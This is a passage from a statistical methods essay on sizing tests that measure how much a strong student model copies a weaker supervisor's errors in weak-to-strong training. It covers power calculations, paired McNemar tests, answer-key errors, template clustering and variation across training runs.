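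Burns and colleagues built something very close to this. They added a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's verdict ("correct" or "incorrect") as an opinion, then asked the student for its own. The student could fit its training labels perfectly by repeating the supervisor's verdict. Its average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the same tasks without the added sentence. If copying was the only cause of the shortfall, this student copied the supervisor on 99.8% of items. Adding the confidence loss raised PGR to about 0.8 on the original tasks but only to 0.046 here, although a few tasks did much better.

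A student built to imitate its supervisor is a useful check on the test. If its measured gap is far from 1 − e, the items or the scoring are probably faulty, and the test can't be trusted on subtler students.

However, reading a verdict from the prompt is easier than predicting one from the question. A second imitator, trained on a very large number of the supervisor's labels without any hint, would give a more realistic upper limit. If it repeats 80% of the supervisor's errors instead of all of them, this student could pick up at most about 50 points from labels alone.

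A complete imitator, at the top of the scale, is a poor target for planning because it is so easy to detect. An example is a test with ten divergence items and e = 30%, where the students are compared using Fisher's exact test.

| Share of errors copied | Error-copying rate | Imitation gap | Power with ten items |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 70 points | 95% |
| Half | 65% | 35 points | 18% |
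| A fifth | 44% | 14 points | 3% |

Ten items are enough to detect a complete imitator, but a test of that size would miss, about four times in five, a student that copies half of the errors.

### Earlier measurements

Published experiments narrow the range only slightly. Goel and colleagues' averages suggest a difference of 7 points. Burns and colleagues' GPT-4 student recovered about half of the performance gap on language tasks, which would imply a difference of 35 points if copying caused the whole shortfall and e was 30%. The number of items needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the difference, so a test planned for 7 points needs about 25 times as many items as one planned for 35.

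Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, explain why taking an effect size from earlier work tends to fail. Journals favour significant results, so published effects are too large on average, and pooling them in a meta-analysis keeps the bias. Even without that bias, a single study is usually too noisy to help. Experts who have read the same literature overestimate effects too.

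They suggest thinking about a distribution of effects instead of one average. The researcher starts with X, the effect when the treatment works as intended, and supposes that real effects range from zero to about X, with a middle value of half of X. The researcher then estimates the share of cases in which the treatment does nothing at all. The expected average is

(1 − share with no effect) × 0.5X

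For medicine and social science Gelman and colleagues propose a default share of 50%, which amounts to dividing X by four.

The method applies to imitation if supervisor errors take the place of patients. X is then the gap for an error that the student learns completely (70 points in the running example), and the share with no effect is the share of errors that the student cannot predict. If half of the supervisor's errors are random slips, the expected gap is 0.5 × 0.5 × 70 = 17.5 points. No evidence shows that a default taken from patients suits language models, so the figure is only a starting point. The calculation is still useful because the experimenter has to consider which of the supervisor's errors a student could learn.

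### Working back from the consequences

How much copying is acceptable depends on what the student is for, so none of these measurements can determine it. In the copying model, the number of extra errors copying causes on divergence items is the number of those items times the gap. The grader from the opening example errs on 100 answers in 1,000. If a developer can accept 5 additional wrong approvals per 1,000 answers, the smallest gap that matters is 5/100, or 5 percentage points.

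The same tolerance allows a much smaller gap if another model trains on the student's approval. That model will tend to produce whatever the student wrongly rewards, so confident wrong answers may become more common. If they grow to half of all answers, a gap of only 1 point produces 5 additional wrong approvals per 1,000 answers.

A developer might care more about the benefit of using a stronger model than about the number of errors. Suppose the student must keep at least 90% of its potential gain over the supervisor. Under the copying model PGR is 1 − c, so c can be at most 0.1, and with e at 30% the limit on the gap is 7 points. The limit should also depend on the kind of error. A 1-point gap could be intolerable if the student is copying a supervisor's failure to notice security flaws in code, while a 20-point gap might not matter if it is copying the supervisor's preferences for variable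 names.

Researchers have to choose the target difference, however they justify it, before they collect data or count the available items. Gelman and Carlin mention the "sample size samba", in which researchers adjust the assumed effect until it justifies the sample they already have. Imitation tests are prone to this because divergence items are often scarce, and a generous tolerance makes 20 of them look sufficient.

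### Errors that a student can learn

How large a gap to expect depends heavily on the kind of errors the supervisor makes. In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Burns and colleagues varied the kind of errors while holding the supervisor's accuracy fixed.

One experiment used simple linear classifiers instead of full language models, and trained them on the internal features that a mid-sized model computes for science questions. The student could use all of the supervisor's features plus others, so it was able to reproduce every verdict. The supervisor trained on 10,000 questions and then labelled 13,000 others for the student. The student hardly improved on its supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right. Agreement still stayed below 100%, which the team attributed to the limited data and to a mild penalty on large weights.

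The team then replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones. The new student was far more accurate than its labels. In a third version, the team added random errors to the verdicts of a supervisor with 300 features. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor was without them, so it had removed the random errors and kept the learnable ones.

A further experiment returned to fine-tuned language models and compared six sets of labels with equal accuracy. One set contained a small model's real errors. For the others, the team took correct labels and flipped some of them:

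- at random
- on the longest prompts
- on the shortest prompts
- on the questions where the reference student was least confident
- on the questions where the reference student was most confidently right

PGR varied widely between the six, and the course of training differed too. Students learned the "longest prompt" errors very quickly. With a small model's errors, they often improved for a while before starting to copy them, and with random errors they often kept improving throughout.

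Of the two sets based on confidence, the one where the reference student is unsure has a high e, which leaves little room for a gap. In the other, the reference student is confidently right, so e is close to zero and a complete imitator would show a gap of nearly 100 points.

When a human grader rewards confident, detailed answers, the grader's errors probably resemble the "longest prompt" labels more than they resemble a small model's errors, because length and tone are surface features. A gap measured with a small model as supervisor may therefore underestimate the gap with a human grader.

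### The part of an error that a student inherits

*Accuracy Is Not Value* calculates exactly how much of a supervisor's error is learnable for a simple kind of student. The student predicts a number as a weighted sum of fixed features, and training finds the weights that minimize its squared distance from the supervisor's answers. The student learns in full the part of the supervisor's error that its features can express, and none of the rest.

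The student may also be unable to express the correct answers perfectly. With A for the average squared error that remains even after training on correct labels,

student's error = A + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

In the paper's example, A is 2 and the supervisor's average squared error is 5, the sum of components of size 4 and 1.

| Component that the student can represent | Component that it cannot | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
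|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

A reference student would have an error of 2 in both rows, so supervision adds 1 in the first row and 4 in the second. This added error is the squared-error counterpart of the imitation gap. The student does better than its supervisor in the first row and worse in the second. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the split is unknown, this student's error could be anywhere from 2 to 7.

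Only correct labels can show which case applies; more unlabelled data would not help. *Accuracy Is Not Value* constructs two situations in which the supervisors and students make identical predictions on every input, yet training on a given supervisor helps in one and hurts in the other. The proofs cover squared error and linear students, and the experiments use synthetic data, so the results can't be used to forecast what would happen with a language model.

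Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a related rule that uses the disagreement between student and supervisor. They call the average squared distance between the two sets of predictions the *misfit*, and proved that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The misfit is the part of the supervisor's error that the student did not reproduce. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 4, the student's error is at most 1. The simplest version of the proof assumes that the student can represent the correct answers (A = 0) and that training finds the best available fit to the supervisor's labels. It also assumes that the set of functions available to the student is convex, meaning that a blend of any two is also in the set. In experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain closely matched the misfit.

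Disagreement is easy to measure, but a large misfit does not prove that a student copies little. The careless student from the earlier comparison disagrees with its supervisor more often than the copying student does, but is no more accurate. Its extra disagreement comes from bad training, which the theorem excludes by assuming the best fit.

### More labels, larger students

Labels from a fallible supervisor carry random slips and systematic errors, and collecting more of them removes only the slips. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives the formula for a student that fits d features to n labels by least squares:

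student's error = B + τ²d / (n − d − 1)

B is the supervisor's systematic error, and τ² is the variance of its random error. With B = 0.05, τ² = 1 and 10 features, the student's error is 0.55 after 31 labels and 0.06 after 1,011. As the error falls, the systematic part grows from 9% of it to 83%.

Burns and colleagues expected the same of language models. They argued that with unlimited data, plain training on the supervisor's labels should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. Their students did better partly because the training was brief and used limited data.

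Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain how a shortage of labels can help. In their first model, the supervisor and student use the same features and fitting method, and both train to completion. If the student has at least as many labels as features, it reproduces the supervisor exactly. With fewer labels, it can keep only part of what the supervisor learned. It tends to keep the features that vary most, which under some conditions carry more truth than error.

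In a simulation with 400 features and a supervisor trained on 200 examples, the student began to beat its supervisor at about 17 labels, and with 400 labels it would be an exact copy. With noisier data and a different spread of feature sizes, the student did better than its supervisor with one or two labels, worse with 3 to 29, and better again from 30.

Their second model gives the student more features than the supervisor. The student can improve on its supervisor only if the number of labels or features, whichever is scarcer, falls within a limited range. Adding more of the other then helps. A larger student may therefore inherit either more or less of its supervisor's error, depending on how many labels it receives, so the 2023 trend, in which larger students repeated fewer errors, may not hold for students trained on much more data.

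The models are linear, but Zeinalpour and Najafi point to experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) in which language models behaved similarly. Past a certain number of labels, students overfitted to their teacher and their advantage over the teacher shrank towards zero. A developer who measures the gap with 10,000 labels and then trains on a million should expect the gap to grow. The reference student also needs the same number of labels as the student under test, because a student with very few labels makes mistakes from lack of training, and these could be mistaken for copying.

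### Why a promising pilot overstates the gap

Planning the main test around a small pilot's estimate of the gap works badly, especially when the pilot's result is significant, even though the many influences on the gap make a pilot the obvious step.

The test with 20 divergence items had a standard error of 13.9 points, so an estimate is significant only if it exceeds 1.96 × 13.9, or about 27 points. If the true gap is 15 points, every significant estimate in the right direction is at least 1.8 times the true gap. These estimates average about 35 points.

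Gelman and Carlin call the average ratio of significant estimates to the true effect the *exaggeration ratio*. They also calculate how often a significant estimate has the wrong sign, which here would mean that the student appears to copy less than the reference student when it really copies more. For a true gap D and a standard error s, with Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

power = 1 − Φ(1.96 − D/s) + Φ(−1.96 − D/s)

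probability of a wrong sign, given significance = Φ(−1.96 − D/s) / power

| Power | True gap in standard errors | Exaggeration ratio | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.8 | 1.12 | about 1 in a million |
| 50% | 1.96 | 1.4 | about 1 in 11,000 |
| 19% (the 20-item test) | 1.08 | 2.3 | about 1 in 160 |
| 6% | 0.25 | 9.7 | about 1 in 4 |

The figures for 80% and 6% power are Gelman and Carlin's, and the others follow from the same calculation. Their 6% case was a published survey that reported a 17-point difference in voting preference between women at different points of the menstrual cycle. They judged 2 points to be at the upper end of plausible differences.

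The number of items needed is proportional to the inverse square of the difference, so overestimating the difference can leave a study far too small. An experimenter who planned for 35 points when the truth was 15 would collect less than a fifth of the necessary items. Gelman and colleagues give the example of a medical pilot in which 94% of treated patients and 90% of untreated patients survive, a difference of 4 points with a standard error of 4. If the true difference is 1 point, the main study needs 16 times as many patients as it would for the pilot's 4 points.

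### Planning with a lower bound

Planning the main test around a gap near the bottom of the pilot's confidence interval is safer. Subtracting 0.84 standard errors from the estimate gives a one-sided 80% lower bound, which falls below the true gap in about 80% of repeated pilots. A main test sized to detect that bound will therefore have at least its intended power about 80% of the time, compared with about half the time for a test sized to detect the estimate itself.

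If a student repeats 44% of the supervisor's errors in a pilot with 200 divergence items, and the reference student makes 30% of them, the estimated gap is 14 points with a standard error of 4.8. The lower bound is then 10 points, and a main test sized for that bound needs about twice as many items as one sized for the estimate. For the 20-item test, the estimate is 15 points and the bound is 3.3, so the main test needs about twenty times as many items, and a pilot that small is almost no use for deciding how large the main test should be.

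The bound allows for noise in the pilot but not for selecting pilots by significance. If an experimenter goes ahead only after a significant pilot, the typical estimate from the 20-item test is 35 points and the bound is 23, well above the true gap of 15. The blog post *Yes, it makes sense to do design analysis* (2017) makes this point about an estimate of 42 with a standard error of 20, advising against assuming an effect of 42 "or even 22". To avoid the problem, the experimenter has to either commit to using the pilot whether or not it is significant or plan for a smaller gap than the bound.

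Another approach, described in *Sample size planning for pilot studies* (2021), is to make the pilot large enough that the main study has only a small chance of falling below some minimum power. Suppose the main test aims for 80% power, and the experimenter wants no more than a 10% chance that its real power is below 60%. Power falls below 60% if the pilot overestimates the gap by more than about 26%, so the pilot must be large enough to do this no more than one time in ten. That takes roughly three times as many items as the main test would need if the true gap were known, and a pilot of that size could serve as the main test.

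Small pilots are better suited to measuring other things, such as how often the supervisor errs and how often the reference student makes the same errors. A rough value of e is enough for planning, because the standard error of a proportion changes slowly with the proportion. Planners can then set the target gap from the consequences of copying, without a pilot.

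## How many divergence items are needed

Once the planner has chosen a target gap, a calculation gives the number of divergence items needed. It applies only to two particular trained models, the student under test and the reference student. Retraining either model would change some of its answers, and the calculation doesn't account for that variation.

### The two-proportion formula

Write p₁ for the student's true error-copying rate, p₂ for the reference student's, and D for the gap between them. If each student answers n divergence items, the estimated gap has a standard error of

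s = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

An estimate is significant at the 5% level if it lies more than 1.96s from zero. Estimates scatter around the true gap, and 80% of them fall above D − 0.84s. The test therefore has 80% power when D − 0.84s equals 1.96s, which means that the true gap must be 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / D²

Here z_α/2 is 1.96 for a significance level α of 5%, and z_β is 0.84 for a false-negative rate β of 20%. The square of their sum is about 7.85. Distinguishing a rate of 50% from one of 30% requires 7.85 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 91 divergence items per student. Distinguishing 35% from 30% requires about 1,374.

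| Reference student's rate | 5-point gap | 10-point gap | 20-point gap | Student copies a fifth of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 683 | 197 | 59 | 71 |
| 30% | 1,374 | 354 | 91 | 183 |
| 50% | 1,562 | 385 | 91 | 385 |
| 80% | 903 | 197 | 32 | 1,445 |

For a fixed gap, the number of items needed is highest when the rates are near one half, because proportions are noisiest there. The last column holds the copying probability fixed instead. Its values rise throughout because the gap shrinks as the reference student makes more of the same errors on its own.

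In the earlier example, going from two answer options to four lowered the reference student's rate from 30% to 10%. According to the same column, this reduces the number of items needed from 183 to 71.

A test with 80% power misses a gap of the target size one time in five. That miss rate is high when a missed gap would be mistaken for a good result. Compared with 80% power, 90% power requires 34% more items and 95% power requires 66% more.

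### Pairing the answers: McNemar's test

The formula treats the two sets of answers as independent, but both students normally answer the same items and tend to find the same ones hard. McNemar's test accounts for this by using only the *discordant pairs*, which are the items where exactly one student gives the supervisor's wrong answer. The other items cannot show which student copies more. If training on the supervisor's labels added no copying, each student would be equally likely to be the one giving the supervisor's wrong answer in a discordant pair.

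Suppose only the student gives the supervisor's error on x items, and only the reference student gives it on y items. The difference is significant at the 5% level if (x − y)² / (x + y) exceeds 3.84. When x + y is small, experimenters should use exact binomial probabilities instead. *evalci*, a software library for comparing language models (Chandrahas, 2026), switches to the exact version when x + y is below 25.

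In the test with 20 divergence items, the student made 7 of the grader's errors and the reference student made 4. If those 4 were all among the student's 7, there are three discordant pairs, and in each one only the student made the grader's error, as expected from copying. Three coin tosses land the same way a quarter of the time, so the two-sided P value is 0.25. The test needs at least six discordant pairs to reach significance at the 0.05 level.

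With ψ for the share of divergence items that are discordant, the sample size becomes

n = 7.85 × (ψ − D²) / D²

The gap alone therefore does not determine the power. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) makes this point about clinical trials, and *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives an example from AI. With the same number of questions, a gain of 3.0 points was better evidence than a gain of 3.5 points, because the systems compared for the smaller gain seldom disagreed.

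The copying model gives a rough forecast of ψ. If a student copies a fifth of the supervisor's errors and the reference student makes 30% of them, D is 14 points. If the student otherwise always answered as the reference student does, every discordant pair would come from copying, so ψ would be 14% and 49 items would be enough. Real models are less consistent. Goel and colleagues found that retraining a model on different data flipped about 11% of its predictions. If the two students' own answers differ that often, equally in both directions, the differences add 0.8 × 11% to ψ, because the student answers by itself 80% of the time. ψ is then 22.8%, and the test needs 84 items.

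| Gap above a 30% reference rate | Items without pairing | Items with pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,374 | 470 |
| 10 points | 354 | 145 |
| 14 points | 183 | 84 |
| 20 points | 91 | 47 |

The 11% flip rate is an average over all test items. Answers probably flip more often on divergence items, which tend to be harder. At a flip rate of 20%, detecting the 14-point gap would take 113 items instead of 84.

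These savings are realistic. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. The factor ranged from 1.33 to 5.39 and closely followed 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two models' scores on the same questions. Kotawala also describes a mistake that halves the estimate, which is to use a formula that contains only one model's variance and multiply the result by 1 − ρ. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, this gives 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028.

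An exact calculation roughly confirms the figure of 84 items. *Qistas* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026), a plan for testing whether language models treat social groups alike, calculates how uneven the true split of discordant pairs must be for McNemar's test to reach 80% power. The split must be about 84% to 16% with 15 discordant pairs, 80% to 20% with 20, and 77% to 23% with 25. In the imitation example, 84 items give about 19 discordant pairs with a true split of 81% to 19%, which is just about enough for 80% power.

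Planners do not control the number of discordant pairs and can only guess it beforehand. A blinded review, as used in clinical trials, lets them correct that guess. After a first batch of items, someone counts how often the two students disagree, without looking at which one sided with the supervisor. The team then adjusts the number of items to the observed disagreement rate, ψ, while keeping the target gap fixed.

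### From divergence items to a whole test

If the supervisor errs on a share d of items, a test needs n/d items to contain n divergence items on average. For example, if the supervisor is wrong 10% of the time, a test needs 840 items to average 84 divergence items. The actual count varies, so a test needs about 1,000 items to have a 95% chance of containing at least 84.

In the averages that Goel and colleagues published, supervisors were wrong on 20.8% of items, and the gap was about 7 points above a 52% reference rate. With these values, the unpaired formula gives 788 divergence items, which requires a test of about 3,800 items. Most of the effort goes into finding the divergence items, because every candidate needs both a correct answer and a verdict from the supervisor. The students only have to answer the divergence items, plus some ordinary ones to check their general competence.

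**Scoring every item shrinks the gap.** Suppose the experimenters don't sort the items and instead compare how often each student agrees with the supervisor over the whole test. If the students do equally well where the supervisor is right, those items add nothing to the gap, and the overall gap is d × D. When d is 10%, a 14-point gap on the divergence items becomes 1.4 points overall.

Ordinary items add noise. If the two students disagree on 5% of them, a paired test on all items needs about 2,700 items, compared with 840 for a test on divergence items alone. The difference would be negligible if the students never disagreed on ordinary items.

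Overall accuracy is a still weaker measure. With d at 10%, the copying student from the earlier comparison gains 0.9 points of overall accuracy on ordinary items and loses 1.4 on the divergence items, a net loss of half a point. An unpaired test would need about 45,000 items to detect that loss, compared with 1,830 when testing the divergence items.

Companies that run experiments on their websites have the same problem when a change reaches only some users. Chen, Liu and Xu (2018) describe in *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* how LinkedIn handles it by analysing only users the change could have affected. Their derivation shows that including other users always weakens the test statistic. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024), however, allows that including unaffected users can help if their responses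 vary little.

Restricting the analysis can itself introduce bias. Chen and colleagues report that about 10% of LinkedIn's restricted experiments used to be biased. In one, the company tested a job-recommendation algorithm on people who were not actively looking for work. The better algorithm made some of them more active, so they dropped out of the results. A test for imitation can guard against this by defining divergence items using only the supervisor's verdict and the answer key, not the students' answers.

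### Wrong answer keys

Even a small error rate in the answer key can create many false divergence items. If the supervisor is wrong on 10% of 1,000 two-choice items and the key is independently wrong on 2%, they would disagree on about 116 items, and on about 18 of those the supervisor would be right and the key wrong.

| Supervisor | Key | Items | How the item appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | 98 | divergence item, correctly |
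| right | wrong | 18 | divergence item, falsely |
| wrong | wrong | 2 | ordinary item, falsely |
| right | right | 882 | ordinary item, correctly |

Of the 116 apparent divergence items, 18 are false, or 15.5%.

If both students always give the supervisor's correct answer on the false items, the reference student's measured rate rises from 30% to 41% and the copying student's from 44% to 53%. The gap shrinks from 14 points to 11.8, which alone raises the required number of items 1.4-fold. The rates also move closer to one half, where they have more sampling variance. With both effects, the unpaired comparison needs 276 apparent divergence items instead of 183, about 1.5 times as many.

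Pairing helps here too, because the false items are not discordant and so do not affect McNemar's test. The requirement rises only from 84 to 101 items. The total test length hardly changes, because the key's mistakes also add apparent divergence items. But adding items does not remove the bias, and the estimated gap would still be near 11.8 points. The estimate could therefore fall just below the smallest gap that matters when the true gap is above it.

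The problem gets worse as supervisors improve. If the key is still wrong on 2% of items, false items make up 28% of apparent divergence items when the supervisor errs on 5% of items, and 50% when it errs on 2%.

A 2% error rate may also be optimistic. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) reports that 8.09% of 30,908 image labels disagreed with corrected ones. At that rate, if the supervisor is wrong 10% of the time, 44% of apparent divergence items would be false. In language benchmarks, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces many wrong answer keys to errors that later benchmarks inherited from earlier ones, sometimes across many generated variants of one question. Other items had no single best answer.

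Automatic checks can miss most of these mistakes. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes how seven annotators reviewed a collection of scanned documents over about two years and found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of test pages. Software that looks for suspicious labels estimated an error rate of only 2% to 6%, because it relied on a model that was trained on the same labels and had learned the consistent mistakes as if they were correct.

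A test for imitation requires rechecking only the apparent divergence items, 116 answers out of 1,000 in the example, and discarding the false ones. This misses the two items on which the supervisor and the key are both wrong, but they are too few to matter. The reviewer should not see which answer came from the supervisor and which from the key.

### Items built from one template

All these formulas assume that the items are independent, but benchmark builders often generate many versions of one template by changing names and numbers. If a student copies the supervisor's error on one version, it will probably copy it on the others, so ten versions give less information than ten unrelated items.

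The standard correction multiplies the required number of items by the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of items per template. In this formula, ρ is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that lies between templates. At ρ = 0 the items are independent. At ρ = 1 every version of a template gives the same result, and only the number of templates counts.

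*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made from templates. For a small open model, ρ was 0.74. With ten versions per template, the design effect is 7.66, so 100 problems from ten templates give about as much information as 13 independent ones. When Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems, the model's score had a standard deviation of 9.2 points with ten templates and 2.7 points with a hundred. With ten templates, 95% confidence intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

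The measured ratio of 9.2 to 2.7, about 3.4, is larger than the 2.8 that the design effect predicts. The draws with a hundred templates used a large part of the available pool, so they resembled one another more than draws from an unlimited pool would. Qiu shows that correcting for this brings the prediction to within a few percent of the measured ratio, and recommends estimating ρ from a pilot with at least 15 sources.

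A paired test of imitation depends on the ρ of the item-by-item difference between the two students. This can be much lower than the ρ of either student's scores, because pairing cancels whatever makes a template hard for both. Kotawala measured it for neighbouring models on a leaderboard based on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions in 14 subjects, and found a median of 0.001. But ρ was 0.036 for one pair whose difference came mainly from a few subjects. With about 859 questions per subject, that gave a design effect of 31.5 and raised the number of questions needed from 432 to 13,621.

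Copied errors may well cluster in this way, since a supervisor who misjudges one version of a question will often misjudge all of them. If ρ for the difference were as high as 0.74, the test that needed 84 independent divergence items would need 644 items from 65 templates at ten per template, or 147 items from 74 templates at two per template. Writing more versions of each template therefore barely reduces the number of templates required. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 question variants per underlying rule and a ρ of about 0.90. Its design effect is about 40, which leaves an effective sample of about 130 questions.

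### Sampling several answers per item

Some students generate their answers at random from a probability distribution, so one may repeat the supervisor's error on one attempt and avoid it on the next. Averaging several answers to the same item removes part of this noise. Miller gives the paired formula for K answers per item from each model:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / D²

The terms σ₁² and σ₂² are the two students' answer noise, the variance between repeated answers to the same item. The term ω² measures how much the difference between the students' average scores varies from item to item, and extra answers to the same item do not reduce it.

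In Miller's example, a test has 198 questions, ω² is 1/9 and each σ² is 1/6. Taking ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference the test can detect with 80% power from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.6, so most of the benefit comes from the first ten.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, tested whether real models have enough answer noise to make averaging worthwhile. Across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models, answer noise in paired comparisons was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models ordinarily have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing alone reduces this to about 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

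Repeated answers to the same item do not count as new items. Lamberti (2026), in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, ran each of 36 coding tasks 13 times under each of two conditions. Repeated runs of a task were so alike that, for one outcome, the 468 pairs carried only as much information as about 45 independent pairs. The analysis therefore averaged the runs of each task before comparing the 36 averages. A test for imitation should likewise average the repeated answers to each divergence item. Since the averages are fractions, the experimenter needs a paired t-test or a bootstrap (which repeatedly redraws items from the sample) instead of McNemar's test.

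Sampling is unnecessary if the student gives a one-word verdict whose probability the experimenter can read directly. Repeated sampling also gains nothing if the student always gives the same verdict on the same item, because there is no answer noise. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, to reduce this noise. Lowering it changes the behaviour under study and can turn answer noise into differences between items, which averaging repeated answers cannot remove. In one of Miller's examples, setting the temperature to zero triples the variance that remains after averaging.

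### Intervals for small tests

The formulas so far use a normal approximation justified by the central limit theorem (CLT), which is poor for small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and found that the usual confidence intervals were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, a nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

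The failure is most obvious when a student copies nothing. If it repeats none of the supervisor's errors on ten divergence items, the estimated standard error is zero, and so is the width of the interval. A better choice for a single rate is the Wilson interval,

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with p for the observed rate and z = 1.96. For 0 errors out of 10 it runs from 0% to 28%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, runs from 0% to 31%. So a student with a perfect record on ten items might still make more than a quarter of the supervisor's errors.

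*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) also finds that these methods are more accurate than the usual interval. With 30 cases and an observed rate of 88%, the usual interval runs from 76% to nearly 100%, and the Wilson interval from 72% to 96%. Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary.

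An interval for the gap is harder to get right. Bowyer and colleagues found that every non-Bayesian method they tried for paired comparisons performed badly in small samples. They recommend a Bayesian method, which starts by treating every rate as equally likely and then updates with the data. A simpler version that ignores the pairing gives an interval from about −12 to +40 points for the test with 20 divergence items, almost the same as the earlier −12 to +42.

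### Selecting items that separate the students

Experimenters need fewer divergence items if they choose ones that a reference student seldom gets wrong, because copying is easier to detect on those items. If the reference student's error rate is 5% instead of 30%, a student that copies a fifth of the supervisor's errors shows a 19-point gap, and the unpaired formula gives 50 items instead of 183. One reference student should select the items and another should provide the comparison, because the first will have answered some of the selected items correctly by luck.

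The result then covers only errors that a stronger model easily avoids. It leaves out harder questions, on which a student may copy the supervisor more.

The drawback of selecting items that models tend to fail is that many may be mislabeled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that about 36% of the labels in ImageNet-Hard, an image benchmark built this way, are wrong by human judgment, so many of its items looked hard only because their labels were wrong.

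Keeping only items on which the student under test and the reference student have already disagreed adds no power, because McNemar's test uses only those items, but it inflates the measured gap. In the example with 84 items, a true gap of 14 points would appear as about 61.

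## How many training runs are needed

The item calculations leave out the variation that comes from retraining. A new random seed changes the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights, which changes the student's error-copying rate. This doesn't matter to a developer who tests a student and releases that same student. But a research paper usually makes a claim about a method, for example that a confidence loss reduces copying, and anyone who uses the method later will train a new student. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between an artifact (one trained model) and the procedure that produced it. One student is a single sample from its procedure, however many items it answers, so a claim about a method needs several training runs of both the student and the reference student.

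### A hundred copies of one model

Training runs that score about the same on ordinary test items can differ greatly on the items that matter. The best-known early demonstration is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned one pretrained copy of BERT, a language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of the model. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test items.

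McCoy and colleagues then used a test set on which shallow rules fail. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that predicts implication whenever the words match will get this wrong. On these subject-object swaps, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. The test questions were the same for every model, so the differences came from training.

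The swaps in this experiment resemble divergence items, although no supervisor was involved. Word matching and real understanding give the same answer on most training examples and differ only on special items. Every model scored at least 93% on items where word matching gives the right answer.

The spread across runs depended on the kind of sentence. On sentences with a prepositional phrase, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%. On passive sentences every run failed. Accuracy never exceeded 4%, so the standard deviation was only 1 point. A spread measured on one kind of supervisor error may therefore be useless for planning a test of another.

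Two runs can also disagree on many items while having similar overall rates. On the ordinary items, the average pair of models disagreed on 6.9% of labels, but no two accuracies were more than 1.2 points apart because most of the differences cancelled out. They didn't cancel out on the swaps, presumably because a model that relies on word matching gets nearly all of those items wrong. Differences in copying probably won't cancel out either if students learn a rule such as "confident answers are right".

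### Luck in pretraining

McCoy and colleagues started all their models from the same pretrained BERT and conjectured that repeating the pretraining would add further variation. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) tested this with 278 small pretrained transformers, far more than anyone could pretrain at full scale. The transformers differed only in their initial weights and data order. Their pretraining data consisted of geometric facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but did not include any city's coordinates.

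Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that connect cities. In each fine-tuning question, the four cities were either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world. The test questions mixed the two groups, so a model needed a single map of the world to answer them.

The final pretraining losses of the 278 models lay within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

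| Tier | Accuracy on mixed questions | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Super | 0.40 or more | 3 |
| Good | 0.30 to 0.40 | 12 |
| Boundary | 0.205 to 0.30 | 47 |
| Bad | 0.205 or less | 216 |

The threshold of 0.205 is just above what a model can score without a joint map. Only 15 models reached the top two tiers, and ordinary measurements were little help in finding them. The 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss included 2 of the 15, about as many as a random selection would. Models that failed on the mixed questions often did as well as the others on the unmixed ones.

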